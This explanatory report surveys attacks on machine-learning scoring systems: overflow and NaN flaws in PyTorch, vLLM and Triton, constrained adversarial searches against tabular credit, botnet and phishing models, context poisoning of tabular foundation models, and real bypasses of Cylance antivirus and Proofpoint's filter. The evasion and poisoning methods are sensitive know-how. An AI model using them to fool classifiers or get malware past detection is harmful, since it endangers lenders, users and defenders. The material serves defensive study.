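One flaw in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, involves `nan_to_num`, a function that replaces NaN with 0 and infinity with the largest finite number available. Snyk's *Integer Overflow or Wraparound Affecting pytorch/pytorch package, versions [0,]* (2025) describes an overflow when a program then converts the result to an integer. In 32-bit floating-point format, the replacement for infinity is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, but a 64-bit integer can hold only about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. On common Intel and AMD processors, the conversion typically returns the most negative integer possible, so an infinitely high value would become an extremely low one. Snyk's entry lists no fixed version, but OSV's *PYSEC-2025-206* (2025), updated in May 2026, gives 2.9.0 as the fix.

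Several other vLLM flaws involve out-of-range or contradictory requests. From version 0.1.0 until 0.19.0, vLLM set no upper limit on `n`, the number of answers a user can request at once. According to NixOS, whose security tracker republishes CVE records, one request with an enormous `n` made the server create millions of copies and run out of memory. From version 0.6.1 until 0.20.0, a text prompt could contain the markers for an image without any image data. When the software looked up the missing data, it raised an error that no code handled, and the worker stopped. A single request was enough to cause this, according to Ecosyste.ms (2026).

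NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server is more relevant because it can run many kinds of model, including scoring models. Wiz's *CVE-2026-24174* reports that in versions before r26.02, an incorrect conversion between numeric types let anyone who could reach the server crash it with a malformed request. NVIDIA rated the severity 7.5. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server EVBufferToJson Uncaught Exception Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes a separate Triton flaw in which unvalidated user data caused an uncaught exception, which also led to a loss of service.

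Upgrading to the listed fixed version does not always remove a flaw. A high-severity flaw affected vLLM 0.10.2 and 0.11.0 through a feature that lets users send numerical vectors instead of text. GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) warns that the original fix only disabled the feature by default, so operators who re-enabled it remained exposed to crashes.

None of these records documents a changed score, and most of the flaws lead to a crash. The damage from crashing a scoring service depends on what the rest of the system does when it receives no score.

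### Failing open and failing closed

A system fails open if it lets requests through when a check or a model breaks, and it fails closed if it blocks them. GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry reproduced from a standard list of software weaknesses, explains that failing open usually results from a wish to keep the product working and so reduce administration and support costs.

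A Cloudflare outage on 18 November 2025 shows how much the default score matters. Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies' sites and uses a machine-learning model to score each request so that those companies can block automated programs, or bots. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions filled the model's feature file with duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed the file past a limit of 200. Cloudflare's newer traffic software crashed and returned error pages. The older software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away large numbers of real visitors. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the company's separately hosted status page happened to go down too, but there was none.

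On this scale a low score indicates a bot. According to *Bot Management Gotchas*, a set of unofficial notes on the product, zero means the scoring did not run. But the customers' rules treated zero as the lowest possible score. On a fraud scale where zero means no risk, the same default would have let everything through.

In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that its systems now keep the last working configuration if a new one is unreadable. If there is no old configuration, the bot classifier fails open, because the company prefers reduced protection to downtime. That seems reasonable for a bot filter whose configuration comes from inside the company. Failing open would be riskier where an outsider can trigger the failure with a single request, or where a wrong approval pays out money. A lender, for example, can usually delay a decision by a day instead.

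The same choice arises for other failures:

| Failure | Result if the system fails open | Result if it fails closed | Safer design |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exception triggers a default score | A low-risk default approves the record | A high-risk default refuses genuine customers | Return "no score" as a separate status and send the record to a person |
| Software fills in a missing value | A blank field counts as average | The system refuses every incomplete record | Ask for required fields again, and flag every value the software fills in |
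| A number overflows | Infinity or a number with the wrong sign earns a good score | The system rejects the record, even if a data feed caused the error | Set limits far below overflow, and test for finite values after each conversion |
| The model times out | Payments go through without a score | Payments stop while the model is slow | Limit the work each request can cause, and use a simple backup rule with a low payment cap |
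| A non-finite value enters a running average | Later NaN scores pass a "block if" rule | The system blocks every later record that uses the average | Test values before updating, and keep a clean copy to restore |

Imputation, or filling in missing values, can give an applicant a much better score than their true values would. Suppose the honest applicant from the earlier examples, who has a default probability of 0.77, leaves the income field blank. The software fills in the average income of 3,000. It can't compute the debt-to-income ratio without a stated income, so it fills in the average ratio of 0.30 too. Both standardised values are then 0, the logit is −1.0 and the default probability is 0.27. This is below the lender's limit of 0.30, so the applicant gets the loan. OpenSSF points out that some Python datasets use NaN to represent missing data, and in a pipeline that does so, typing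 "nan" would have the same effect. A model can learn from a flag for missing income, but only from past applicants, most of whom probably weren't trying to exploit imputation.

Where a pipeline checks for overflow matters because the pipeline may use several number formats. An income of 10³⁹ is finite in 64-bit format and passes a check there, but it becomes infinity in the next step if the model uses 32-bit numbers.

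Attackers may be able to cause a timeout deliberately. NixOS records that in vLLM before version 0.24.0, users could submit a text pattern that the software had to compile before answering, and compilation had no time limit. A pattern with nested repetitions could therefore occupy a worker indefinitely. If a fraud system had a similar weakness and approved any payment still unscored after a fixed time, an attacker could overload the model to get payments approved without a score.

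A single NaN can permanently corrupt a running average. Suppose a payment system updates a customer's average amount as m′ = 0.99m + 0.01x, where x is the latest payment. If x is NaN even once, m′ becomes NaN and stays NaN, and so does any feature that compares a new payment with the average. An average over the last 100 payments also stays NaN if the software updates the total by subtracting the oldest amount, because NaN minus NaN is NaN. In OpenSSF's example, a program adds up package weights and rejects any addition that would take the total above 100. Once someone adds "NaN", the total is NaN and the limit never applies again. Adding negative infinity also defeats the limit, because the total stays at negative infinity whatever finite weights are added later.

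### Whether the flaw is in the model or the application

MITRE, which maintains the CVE catalogue of flaws in particular products, also publishes a list of general types of weakness called CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration). *CWE-1039* covers products that use machine learning to recognise complex inputs, such as images or audio, but do not properly detect or handle inputs constructed to cause a wrong classification. The entry attributes the weakness partly to inadequate training data and testing, and partly to developers who don't validate inputs before they reach the model. It recommends changes to the model, such as training on adversarial examples, and to the surrounding system, such as calling in a person or backup software when confidence is abnormally high or low. A test for abnormally high confidence would catch the false income that gave a default probability of 8 × 10⁻²³.

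NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model which misclassifies an adversarial input is doing what its training made it do, and that the fault lies with the application that failed to control access or detect the input. The article compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form. The database works as designed, and the application should have cleaned the input. NVIDIA would consider a CVE for a model only if the model failed in a way that violated a security property and the problem was specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users fix it. It allows one narrow exception, for models deliberately poisoned in training.

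The two positions conflict less than they appear to. CWE-1039 describes a weakness in a product, which includes the application, and NVIDIA accepts that an application can deserve a CVE. NVIDIA's account fits the case of a false income of 100,000 well, because any logistic model with a negative weight on income responds the same way, and the lender can fix the problem by checking the ratio and verifying the income. There is little to dispute about the vLLM temperature flaw, because GitHub, which assigned its CVE number, classifies it as improper validation of an input's type, not as CWE-1039.

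NVIDIA's exception seems too narrow for a model that a vendor distributes to many customers. If an input pattern defeats that model but not its competitors, customers need to know which version to replace, even if nobody planted the weakness. The antivirus product Cylance received a vulnerability note for roughly this reason. However, MITRE is also cautious, allowing analysts to apply CWE-1039 only after a careful search for the original mistake and acknowledging in the entry that this part of its list lacks more specific categories.

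The outcome of this dispute affects which flaws appear in the records. If vendors follow NVIDIA's approach, weaknesses in trained models will rarely receive CVEs. A lender's in-house scoring code will rarely receive one either, because the catalogue mainly covers products that other organisations use. vLLM appears often in the examples above partly because its code is public and many researchers examine it. Counts of records also need checking, because the first of the 129 records that GCVE lists as citing the failing-open weakness is a withdrawn duplicate.

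A vulnerability record can establish that a flaw existed in particular versions and what it allowed, but it does not measure how often attackers use the flaw. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, entered "none" under exploitation for the vLLM temperature flaw on 23 June 2026, the day after the record was published. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-55554 (GCVE-0-2025-55554)* (2025) shows the same entry for the PyTorch flaw, although Snyk lists a proof of concept for it. Snyk also gives that flaw a score of 0.05 per cent on EPSS, a statistical forecast of exploitation over the next 30 days.

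Heise's *AI Tools* reported no indications of attacks using a group of Triton flaws disclosed in 2026, but added that it was unclear how administrators could recognise a server that had already been attacked. A deliberate crash may leave the same error message as an accidental one, so the attack may go uncounted unless the operator also logs the request that caused it.

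## Experiments that attack models within realistic constraints

Suppose the lender fixes every flaw of the kind that vulnerability records describe. Its software rejects non-finite values and checks each application for out-of-range values, wrong types and contradictions between fields. An applicant can still look for a false record that passes every check and gets a favourable score. Researchers have automated this search against models for credit, phishing, network security and hospital care, and it often succeeds.

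### How the search works

Most attacks on images change each pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the model's error. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, adapt this approach to tables with an algorithm called CAPGD. It starts from a record x that the model h classifies correctly as y, and looks for a nearby record with the highest value of

L′(x) = l(h(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ω)

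The first term, l, is the model's loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. The second term adds up the penalties described earlier, one for each broken rule ω. A record therefore gets a high value only if it misleads the model without breaking many rules.

Each round of CAPGD changes the record in the direction that raises L′ fastest. If the new record is further from the original than a set distance ε, the algorithm pulls it back to that distance (projection). It then enforces any rule of the form "field = formula" by recomputing the field from the others.

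The logistic model from the loan example shows how these steps interact. The applicant has an income of 2,250 and a ratio of 0.50, and would in fact default, so the loss is −ln(p). ε is 0.5 standard deviations, measured across both features together.

| Record | Income | Ratio | p | Loss | Penalty | L′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,250 | 0.500 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Best change if the ratio rule is ignored | 2,748 | 0.463 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
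| Best change that obeys the rule | 2,486 | 0.453 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |

Without the rule, the attack would choose the record in the middle row. But payments of 1,125 on an income of 2,748 give a ratio of 0.409, not 0.463, and correcting the ratio would put the record 0.97 from the original, almost twice the permitted distance. The best valid record within ε is in the last row, but its p is still above 0.30, so the lender refuses the loan and the attack fails. The modest lie of claiming an income of 3,340 does get the loan, but that record is 1.79 from the original, so whether the model appears vulnerable depends on the choice of ε.

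Repair also reproduces what happens when a lender's software recomputes the ratio after every edit. In the last row, income rises by 0.16 standard deviations and the ratio falls by 0.47, about three times as much. An attack that changes the two features independently can therefore give wrong results for both what the applicant can achieve and how large a change it takes.

CAPGD also improves on earlier gradient attacks by starting with large steps, halving them when progress slows, and carrying part of each movement over into the next. It runs from two starting points, the original record and a random one nearby, because a search that begins in the wrong place can get stuck among invalid records. When Simonetto and colleagues removed the repair step, CAPGD became clearly weaker on the credit data but hardly changed on the other datasets. TabNet, one of the networks they tested, still detected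 30.4 per cent of bad loans when attacked without the repair step, but 6.3 per cent when attacked with it. Repair probably matters more on the credit data because that data has several non-linear rules, such as the instalment formula.

Gradient attacks need gradients, which tree ensembles lack, and sometimes fail even on models that have them. MOEVA, an algorithm from the 2021 framework by Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, needs only the model's scores. It creates many altered copies of a record, then combines and mutates them over many generations. It keeps the copies that do best on three measures: a low score for the correct class, a short distance from the original and a low total penalty. The standard settings are 100 generations with 100 new copies in each, or about 10,000 candidates per record. An attacker who ran MOEVA against a live lender would have to submit thousands of applications,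 so it is more practical against a copy of the model.

CAA, short for Constrained Adaptive Attack, runs CAPGD first and then uses MOEVA on the records where CAPGD fails. Each algorithm succeeds on some records where the other does not. In a comparison that also included an older search called BF*, only CAPGD succeeded on 477 of the original records, and only MOEVA succeeded on another 953. Running CAPGD first also saves time because it is faster. Against one of the credit models, CAA took 10 seconds and MOEVA alone took 50.

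### TabularBench

TabularBench (Simonetto et al., 2024) used CAA to test more than 200 neural networks on five datasets: credit, botnet traffic, phishing addresses, malware and hospital survival. It compared five network designs, with and without defensive training and synthetic data.

They measure robust accuracy, the share of records that the model still classifies correctly under attack. They calculate it only for the class that the attacker wants to escape, such as loans that ended in default. If the attack produces an invalid record, they restore the original and count it as correctly classified. This assumes a validator that rejects every invalid record.

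| Network | Credit: no attack | Credit: CAA | Credit: CAA after adversarial training | Botnet: no attack | Botnet: CAA | Botnet: CAA after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 70.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 63.0% | 97.8% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 10.4% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 94.0% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 12.1% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
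| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 96.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The credit dataset, LCLD, comes from Lending Club and has 28 features and nine relations between them. Of every 1,000 bad loans, TabTransformer flags 695 without an attack and only 79 under CAA. The attack reverses nearly nine in ten correct refusals, although the attacker can change only about nine of the 28 features. Every successful record obeys the nine relations and stays between the lowest and highest values in the training data, so neither a range check nor a contradiction check based on these relations would stop it.

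However, the changes can be large, and the falsified records can still pass as valid. Simonetto and colleagues set ε to 0.5, and their sample code rescales numeric features to between 0 and 1, so a single field can change by half its training range. Given the maximum income in the Lending Club table discussed earlier, half the income range is more than four million a year.

The dataset also simplifies the lending decision. It contains only loans that Lending Club had approved, and the researchers treat the ones that borrowers failed to repay as loans a model should refuse. No applicant submitted the altered records, and no one asked for a payslip to verify income.

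#### The botnet results

The botnet data has 756 features and 360 constraints, such as a maximum network packet size of 1,500 bytes. So many constraints could leave an attacker little room, and CAPGD, a gradient method, found no successful attack on any of the five models. A company that tested only with CAPGD would have concluded that all five were safe.

MOEVA defeated TabNet completely and cut VIME's accuracy by more than half, but did not affect TabTransformer or STG. The rules were the same for all five models, so they cannot alone explain these differences. The model's design also matters, as does the amount of searching. RLN still caught 94 per cent of botnet traffic after 100 generations, but none after 1,000. VIME's accuracy also fell to zero with the longer search, while TabTransformer and STG remained unaffected.

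On the malware data, all five networks withstood the attack, with robust accuracy of 93 to 97 per cent. The dataset is hard and slow to attack because it has 24,222 features, most of which appear in each of its seven relations. Simonetto and colleagues suggest using it to evaluate future attacks, which is sensible because failing to find a record that fools the networks does not prove that none exists.

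The credit results are more direct evidence that the search can miss successful records. STG's robust accuracy fell from 53.6 to 38.5 per cent when the researchers raised ε from 0.5 to 1, but rose to 48.9 per cent when they raised ε to 5. A larger ε permits everything a smaller one does, so a perfect attack could never do worse with it. The algorithm must have missed records in the larger space that it had found in the smaller one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on how safe a model is against the stated attacker, and a better algorithm can lower it.

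### What happens when researchers ignore the constraints

Simonetto and colleagues argue that tests which ignore constraints overestimate robustness. Their results support this for a system that enforces the constraints. LowProFool, an older attack that ignores relations between features, reduced TabTransformer's accuracy on the credit data only from 69.5 to 69.2 per cent, while CAPGD reduced it to 27.1 per cent and CAA to 7.9 per cent.

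Part of that difference comes from the quality of the algorithms, though. CPGD, the predecessor of CAPGD, penalises broken rules in its objective, yet it did not reduce TabTransformer's accuracy at all. BF* supports categories but ignores relations, and it reduced STG's accuracy on the credit data to 53.0 per cent, slightly lower than CAA did. Accounting for the rules is therefore neither sufficient for a strong attack nor always necessary. Removing only the repair step from CAPGD isolates the effect of constraints better. TabTransformer's accuracy was 38.3 per cent without the step and 27.1 per cent with it, which is a clear difference but much smaller than the one between LowProFool and CAA.

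Whether a test overstates or understates a model's safety also depends on how it treats invalid records. If it counts them as blocked, as TabularBench does, an attack that ignores the rules wastes most of its effort on records that cannot count as successes, and the model looks too safe. If it counts them as successes, the model can look less safe than it would be behind a validator.

The second way of counting is more realistic for a lender that doesn't check its inputs. Attackers can then use every record that CAA finds, valid or invalid, including the contradictory one with an income of 100,000 and a stored ratio of 0.50. The TabularBench figures therefore overstate robustness for this lender, and they can't be used to work out by how much. They are most informative for a lender that already validates its inputs and wants to know which attacks are still possible.

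Tests with and without realistic constraints can also rank models differently. Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to constrained and unconstrained attacks among networks with standard training. When they combined adversarial training with synthetic data, a linear relation appeared for only three of the five network designs. A company that uses an unconstrained test to choose a model could therefore pick one that is less robust to realistic attacks than the alternatives.

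### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. In standard training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce the average loss on the training records. In adversarial training, it first looks for the most damaging permitted change δ to each record, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed records:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ of l(h(x + δ), y) ]

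The results on the credit data varied widely between networks. TabTransformer's robust accuracy rose from 7.9 to 70.3 per cent and RLN's from 0 to 63.0, but VIME's reached only 10.4. STG, which had been the most robust network, became much worse.

Even for TabTransformer, the improvement had a drawback that robust accuracy does not measure. Robust accuracy covers only bad loans, so a model can improve on it by refusing more people. After adversarial training, TabTransformer caught more bad loans even without an attack (73.9 per cent instead of 69.5), but its accuracy over all loans fell from 63.3 to 59.0 per cent. The published precision and recall imply that the standard model wrongly refuses about 38 per cent of borrowers who would have repaid, and the adversarially trained one about 45 per cent. A lender might accept this if attacks were common, but it would lose more good customers whether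 or not anyone attacked.

On the phishing data, adversarial training raised TabNet's robust accuracy from 11.0 to 91.8 per cent, the highest of the five networks. But the retrained model's precision and recall imply that it flags about 59 per cent of legitimate addresses, up from about 5 per cent before, which is too many for any company to deploy it. A model that flagged every address would have a robust accuracy of 100 per cent, so robust accuracy means little without the false-positive rate.

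TabNet's zeros on the credit data come from the opposite failure: after adversarial training, it approved every loan. Its accuracy was 79.9 per cent, higher than that of any useful model in the comparison, because about 80 per cent of the borrowers repaid. STG also shifted towards approving loans and flagged only about one bad loan in six. Both models may have learned less than their competitors, or their decision thresholds may be in the wrong place. STG's AUC fell from 0.709 to 0.679 (0.5 is chance), so it still ranked borrowers moderately well by risk, and a new threshold might recover much of what it lost.

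Synthetic records can improve the results, but no method was best in every case. Cutmix builds a new record by mixing half the features of two real records from the same class. It was the simplest method compared, yet it performed best in 7 of 20 combinations of dataset and network. Mixing fields from two borrowers can also create contradictions, for example when the instalment comes from one loan and the amount from another.

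### The cost of a false record

A fixed distance makes models easy to compare but describes an applicant's choices poorly. Kireev and colleagues instead assume that an attacker goes ahead only if the gain minus the cost reaches a minimum margin. Suppose an applicant wants at least 100 from an attempt, and the lender asks for a payslip that would cost 300 to forge. A loan worth 2,000 to the applicant leaves a profit of 1,700, so the attack is worthwhile. A loan worth 350 leaves only 50, which is below the applicant's minimum. Without the payslip requirement, entering a false income would cost almost nothing and both attacks would go ahead. The requirement therefore deters the smaller attack without any change to the model.

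The rule also changes which records need protection. Under a fixed distance limit, a fraud model that misses ten fraudulent payments of 200 looks worse than one that misses a single payment of 5,000, even though missing the single payment loses more money.

The drawback is that someone has to estimate how hard each field is to falsify. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by calculating the difficulty automatically, from the number of fields an attack changes and the size of the changes in standardised units. The method is therefore easy to apply to new datasets, but it assumes that a change of one standard deviation is about equally hard to make in any field, when a typed income is clearly easier to falsify than a credit-bureau balance.

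#### Rules that come from the data

CaFA also automates the search for rules. Simonetto and colleagues had to work out the relations in their datasets from the definitions of the features. CaFA instead uses a database algorithm to find denial constraints, which are combinations of comparisons that can't all be true for a pair of records. In the loan example, such an algorithm might find this rule:

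No record can have payments at most as high as another record's, an income at least as high, and a higher debt-to-income ratio.

The rule follows from the way the lender computes the ratio, but an algorithm can find it by comparing records, without being given the formula. The rule also catches the contradictory application from the beginning of the example. A genuine borrower has payments of 1,500, an income of 5,000 and a ratio of 0.30. The altered record has lower payments (1,125) and a higher income (100,000), yet its ratio is 0.50.

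A rule derived from data may accept impossible records, as this one would if the false ratio were only slightly too high and no genuine record were close enough to expose it. It may also reject genuine records, if the pattern held in the sample only by coincidence. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the ability to reject impossible records soundness and the ability to accept genuine ones completeness. CaFA uses "soft" rules, which a small share of the training records can break, so that a few typing errors don't hide a real rule.

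With the rules in place, CaFA first finds a change that misleads the model while respecting types and ranges. A constraint solver then adjusts the record to satisfy the relations as well, while trying to keep the wrong classification. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on three datasets and two neural networks, assuming an attacker who knows the network and has a sample of the data. They report that, compared with earlier attacks, it produced more records that both misled the model and satisfied the rules, and it changed fewer fields by smaller amounts. In a test on phishing pages, its records were also easier to turn into actual web pages, which matters because valid features are useless to an attacker who cannot build something that produces them.

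The study also weakens the argument that integrity constraints alone protect models. Earlier researchers had used another type of automatically learned rule, found attack success rates of at most 60 per cent, and concluded that constraints make models more robust. With the same type of rule, CaFA's attack algorithm reached 87.6 per cent. The earlier attack had been too weak, as CAPGD was on the botnet data.

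### Tabular foundation models

TabularBench tested networks that learn from one company's data. By contrast, developers train tabular foundation models in advance on large numbers of artificial tables. A user then supplies labelled records, called the context, along with each record to score, and the model infers the pattern from the context without further training.

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran CAA against two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with the constraints enforced. They also tested tree ensembles, which TabularBench had not attacked.

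| Model | Credit: no attack | Credit: CAA | Phishing: no attack | Phishing: CAA | Hospital: no attack | Hospital: CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 9.0% | 97.1% | 25.2% | 70.7% | 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% | 96.7% | 20.2% | 75.5% | 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% | 10.3% | 97.4% | 16.3% | 80.4% | 35.7% |
| Random forest | 64.6% | 27.5% | 95.9% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 11.0% |
| STG | 66.0% | 52.6% | 93.3% | 56.9% | 77.6% | 63.6% |

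The foundation models did much worse than STG, but about as well as XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree model. The XGBoost results also show the limits of the flat response described earlier. Below an ensemble's highest split threshold, a small change can send the record to a different leaf at many points, and CAA finds them.

Djilani and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model and its context, which few outsiders would. They therefore also tested transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds false records against one model and submits them to another. When the attacker's copy of TabPFNv2 had the same credit context as the target, the target caught 9.2 per cent of bad loans. The target caught 32.6 per cent when the copy had a different sample from the same source, and 46.0 per cent when it had a tenth of the target's context. Keeping the context secret helps, but it doesn't make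 the model safe from someone with similar data.

Altering records to mislead one model sometimes fooled another model more often than attacking that other model directly. The random forest caught 27.5 per cent of bad loans when CAA attacked it directly, but only 6.5 per cent of those that CAA had altered to mislead VIME. The direct search had missed many altered records that would have fooled the forest, so the 27.5 per cent figure overstated its robustness. STG still caught 62.1 per cent of the records altered for VIME, which suggests that its robustness is not only due to the search getting stuck.

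#### Defending the context

A foundation model allows a defence that other models don't, because the operator can change the context without changing the weights. Djilani and colleagues replaced records in the context with altered versions that had misled the model, but kept the correct labels. On the credit data, this raised TabPFNv2's robust accuracy from 9.0 to 41.2 per cent, while its accuracy over all loans fell only from 68.1 to 67.5 per cent. Conventional adversarial training of the weights achieved a robust accuracy of just 12.0 per cent. Changing the context reduced accuracy much less than adversarial training did for TabTransformer, but it left TabPFNv2 far less robust than TabTransformer, which reached 70 per cent robust accuracy.

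Protection also depends on which attack is used in training. When the researchers altered the context with CAPGD only, TabPFNv2 caught 42.0 per cent of bad loans under CAPGD but 14.7 per cent under CAA. An operator who trained and tested with the same weak attack would greatly overestimate how well the model is protected.

#### Comparing attacks with random noise

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) test TabICL, XGBoost and the newer TabPFN-2.5 on two datasets of network traffic, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. Their attacker doesn't know the model's weights, but can query it for probabilities and train a small neural network to imitate its outputs. The attacker then runs a gradient attack on the imitation and submits the resulting records to the real model. The imitation agreed with the real model on about 98 to 99 per cent of unaltered records.

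The experiment's most useful addition is a control for each attack, in which Nassiri and colleagues changed the same records at random, by amounts up to the same limit, and compared how often the model's prediction changed. The limit applies to each feature separately and ranges from 0.05 to 0.50 standard deviations.

On CIC-IDS2017, the attack on TabPFN-2.5 changed predictions 38.0 percentage points more often than noise did at a limit of 0.20. For XGBoost, the largest difference was 38.5 points, at a limit of 0.30. For TabICL, the difference was 35.1 points at 0.05 but only 0.6 points at 0.50, where noise misled the model almost as often as the attack did. Without the noise control, the high success rate at 0.50 would have suggested that the attack was very effective.

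On N-BaIoT, by contrast, TabICL's difference grew from almost nothing at 0.05 to 51.4 points at 0.50, and TabPFN-2.5's reached 54.3 points at 0.30. At 0.50, the attack changed 64.7 per cent of XGBoost's predictions and noise changed 26.1 per cent. An operator cannot tell from a wrong prediction alone that someone caused it on purpose, because a faulty data feed that disturbs many features at once could have a similar effect.

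These results cannot be compared with those from CAA, because Nassiri and colleagues enforce no relations between fields and let the attacker change every feature. Traffic records typically contain counts, totals and averages that come from the same packets, so changing 75 or 114 features independently will often produce contradictions. A validator might block many of the altered records, including the random ones. The researchers acknowledge this and say their results show a weakness in the model but do not prove that an attacker could generate such traffic. Their measure also counts any changed prediction, including cases where the model starts to flag harmless traffic.

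Their experiments on poisoned context test extreme values more directly. They set a few features in some context rows to 10 standard deviations above the mean and labelled those rows as harmless. In the CIC-IDS2017 data, with 10 such rows among 2,000, malicious traffic with the same extreme values passed as harmless 95.9 per cent of the time on TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7 per cent on TabICL. Accuracy on ordinary traffic hardly changed, so routine performance monitoring would probably miss the manipulation. A range check on both the context and the incoming records could catch values this extreme, as long as the operator doesn't set its limits from the poisoned rows.

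## Reported attacks on deployed products

In most of these experiments, researchers attacked models they had trained themselves. A deployed product has other software around the model, and a vendor or bank that can change it after an attack. Researchers have published detailed accounts of attacks on an antivirus program, an email filter and a bank's overdraft model. There is much less evidence about attacks by criminals, and most of it concerns phishing.

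### Game text and the Cylance antivirus

CylancePROTECT is an antivirus product that uses a neural network to decide whether a program file is malicious. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, got malware past it. The researchers learned from the product's detailed logs that it scored files from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign). A slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, scored −852. Because the product runs on the customer's computer, the researchers had its code and could call the scoring function directly, as often as they liked.

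The product extracted properties from a file, such as its time stamp and the text it contained, and converted them into 7,000 features. Three matrix multiplications then reduced the features to one number. Many properties are hard to change without breaking the malware, but adding text is easy. The product looked up each piece of text in a built-in list, and every match changed some of the features.

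The researchers looked for text that the network treated as harmless by examining the product's list of exceptions, which could override the network's score. One exception was for a popular online game. They guessed that Cylance had also retrained the network to accept the game, which might have biased it towards the game's text. They bought the game, copied the text from its main program and appended it to the Mimikatz file. This raised the file's score to +999 without affecting how the malware ran.

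The network combines evidence from many features, so one kind of evidence can outweigh the rest, as the false income did in the logistic model. On the network's internal scale of −1 to 1, the original file scored −0.852764, and the file with the game's text added scored 0.9998944. If the last step was tanh, one of two functions that Skylight mention, the sums before that step were −1.27 and +4.92. The game's text would then have raised the sum by 6.19, nearly five times the amount needed to bring the original file to a neutral score.

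The altered file contained contradictory evidence, with the instructions of a password stealer and the text of a game. A simple integrity constraint can catch a wrong debt-to-income ratio, but it would not have rejected this file, because a program can contain text it never uses. To catch the file, a check would have to compare the text with what the program does, and some genuine programs would probably fail that check too.

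#### Competing success rates

Skylight cut the added text from about 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes and tested it on 384 malicious files. Appending it several times worked better than appending it once. Different success rates appear in other accounts, including SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* and CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a vulnerability note from a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws.

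| Source of the figure | Success rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight Cyber | 88.54% | 384 files, with the text appended several times |
| SecurityWeek | Over 83% | Researchers' claim for 384 files |
| CERT/CC | About 85% | Reported rate for the malicious files tested |
| Cylance, quoted by CERT/CC | 50% | Internal testing |

The first three figures probably describe different stages of the same tests. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 85 and 50 per cent, because a random sample of 384 files would usually give a result within about 4 points of the true rate. Cylance may have used different files or counted successes differently. The gap matters little in practice, because attackers with their own copy of the product can test files in advance and send only those that pass. CERT/CC concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

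Cylance denied that the bypass was "universal" and said it affected one component in certain circumstances. In Skylight's tests, the product still detected 44 of the 384 files, so the bypass was not universal. However, when the researchers ran some altered files on machines protected by Cylance, no other part of the product blocked them.

#### Three repairs

SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* reports that Cylance had fixed its cloud scoring by 21 July 2019, three days after Skylight's post, and planned to update customers' computers over the following days. The company added parser controls that detect manipulated features and stop them from affecting the score, changed the model to detect when certain features have too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

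CERT/CC expected the repairs to block Skylight's text and make similar bypasses harder to find, but thought the remaining features would almost certainly still allow bypasses. It based this judgment on neural networks for images, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files restricts attackers more than images do. The later TabularBench results suggest that the structure might, because all five networks withstood the attack on malware data, though a stronger attack might have succeeded.

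Cylance told CERT/CC that it had fully fixed the problem. On 7 September, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that they could not check the business edition. They published the text the same day, while home users were still exposed.

### Scores in Proofpoint's email headers

Skylight needed a copy of the product, but an attacker can also learn from scores that a product reveals. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* describes this weakness in Proofpoint Email Protection, a mail filter, up to 8 September 2019. The filter wrote scores into email headers. An attacker could collect them, train a copy of the model, use it to learn what earned a good score, and write malicious emails accordingly.

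Outsiders could collect the scores from undeliverable mail. If someone wrote to an address that did not exist, the filter might score the message and pass it on to the customer's mail system, which returned it with a header containing the score. Each returned message was a training example for a copy of the scoring model. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) recommends that customers check whether recipients exist before passing mail on. Customers can also stop adding the header.

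Proofpoint argued that the attack had little practical effect. The copied score was an intermediate value that the product did not use directly to block spam, and the engine that produced it did not detect malware. The company also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers had a second engine that adapted to each recipient. These are good reasons to doubt that the copy could reliably predict the final decision. But frequent rule changes do not necessarily make a copied model useless, because in the transfer attacks described earlier, attacks developed on a copy could work against a target that used different data.

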